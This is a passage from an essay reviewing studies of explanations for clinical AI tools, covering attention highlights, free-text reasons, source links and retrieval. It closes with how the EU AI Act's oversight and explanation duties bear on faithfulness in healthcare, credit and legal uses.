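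- Attention highlights marked the 30 per cent of words with the highest attention weights.
- Similar patients were three earlier cases with notes like the current one.
- Free-text reasons were a short list of arguments for and against the prediction.

Fifteen participants preferred the free-text reasons, 12 preferred LIME, and none preferred the attention highlights. Twenty-one complained that the highlighted words had little to do with the outcome, and several objected to highlights on words such as "of" and "with".

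These preferences don't measure faithfulness. GPT-4 wrote the free-text reasons from the note and the predicted outcome, without access to the classifier's internals. Only the attention highlights came directly from the classifier's own computation. They may also have been unfaithful, for the reasons Jain and Wallace and others gave, but a highlight on "of" isn't evidence of that, because the classifier may in fact have given weight to a word no clinician would consider.

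Participants felt that showing similar patients did more to build trust than either kind of highlighting, because it offered evidence from real cases. But the software searched only for patients whose outcome matched the prediction. If the classifier had wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the software would have shown three similar patients who died, even if most similar patients had survived. Showing the closest cases regardless of outcome would let clinicians see when the evidence is mixed.

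Hou and Wang also screened the examples to exclude obviously wrong or irrelevant explanations. This made the comparison of formats fairer, but the survey couldn't test whether clinicians notice a bad explanation. Participants also weren't asked to make decisions with and without the explanations, so the results measure stated preference rather than reliance.

### Sources that a clinician can check

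Liu, Chen and Ko (2026) argue in *From principles to practice* that, for clinical tools that generate text, linking statements to their sources is often better than scoring the words of the input. If the triage model writes that the patient had a urinary infection last week, a link to the source sentence and its date lets a nurse confirm it in seconds. A heat map would show that the source sentence affected the output, but not whether the output reported it correctly. They also recommend that the system distinguish retrieved text from text the model composed, and refuse to answer when it has too little information.

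In *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) consider attribution methods unsuitable for language models, partly because the same prompt can produce different outputs. That objection goes too far, since researchers can apply these methods to one fixed response. They propose retrieval-augmented generation instead, in which the system searches a collection of documents and the model writes its answer from the results. An answer about treatment could then cite a clinical guideline. They acknowledge that the search can return the wrong document, and that the model can still invent facts or reason unfaithfully when it has the right one.

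A linked source, like Cohen-Wang and colleagues' corroborative citations, can support a statement without being the reason the model made it. Mesinovic and colleagues blur this distinction when they suggest measuring faithfulness by whether the explanation for a drug recommendation agrees with clinical guidelines. The model could have chosen the drug for another reason and then described the guideline accurately.

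Source links also help only people who open them, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never did. Clinicians may open links more often because they are responsible for the patient, but a hospital should measure this before relying on it. The tool that Liu, Chen and Ko give as an example has supported doctors on dialysis rounds since April 2024 but has not yet had a prospective clinical validation.

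Source links and explanations of single outputs also can't show that a system performs badly overall. Sánchez cites an evaluation of a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. Over 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A nurse who sees one alert at a time, each with a reasonable-looking list of abnormal readings, can't notice this.

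### Lawyers, credit officers and the duty to explain

These trials and surveys involved health workers, so they don't show how judges, lawyers, auditors or credit officers respond to persuasive but wrong explanations. The law-school admission questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment come closer to legal work, but the participants were students. Each question also contained everything needed to answer it, whereas a lawyer checking a model's account of the case law has to find and read the cases.

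Credit decisions are also harder to study because a credit officer learns whether an approved borrower repaid, but never whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers therefore lack a reference standard for many of the decisions they want to score. They could use past loans with known outcomes, but those cover only approved applicants.

The law requires explanations in these fields regardless of how well researchers have tested them. The EU AI Act classes uses such as credit scoring, assistance to judges and the triage of emergency patients as high-risk. As Liu, Chen and Ko note, the Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain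 decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions.

Neither article sets a test of faithfulness. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the main reason for a refusal was her income, but the model relied mostly on her postcode. The explanation would sound adequate, but she might spend a year raising her income without improving her chances. To check the stated reason, the bank would have to change the income and the postcode separately and see which one changes the result.

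The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Other laws may already matter in hospitals. Mesinovic and colleagues point to growing agreement, under the EU's data protection regulation and national health laws, that clinicians need to understand the medically relevant factors behind an output, even when that output is only advice. A list of such factors meets that need only if the model used them to produce the output.
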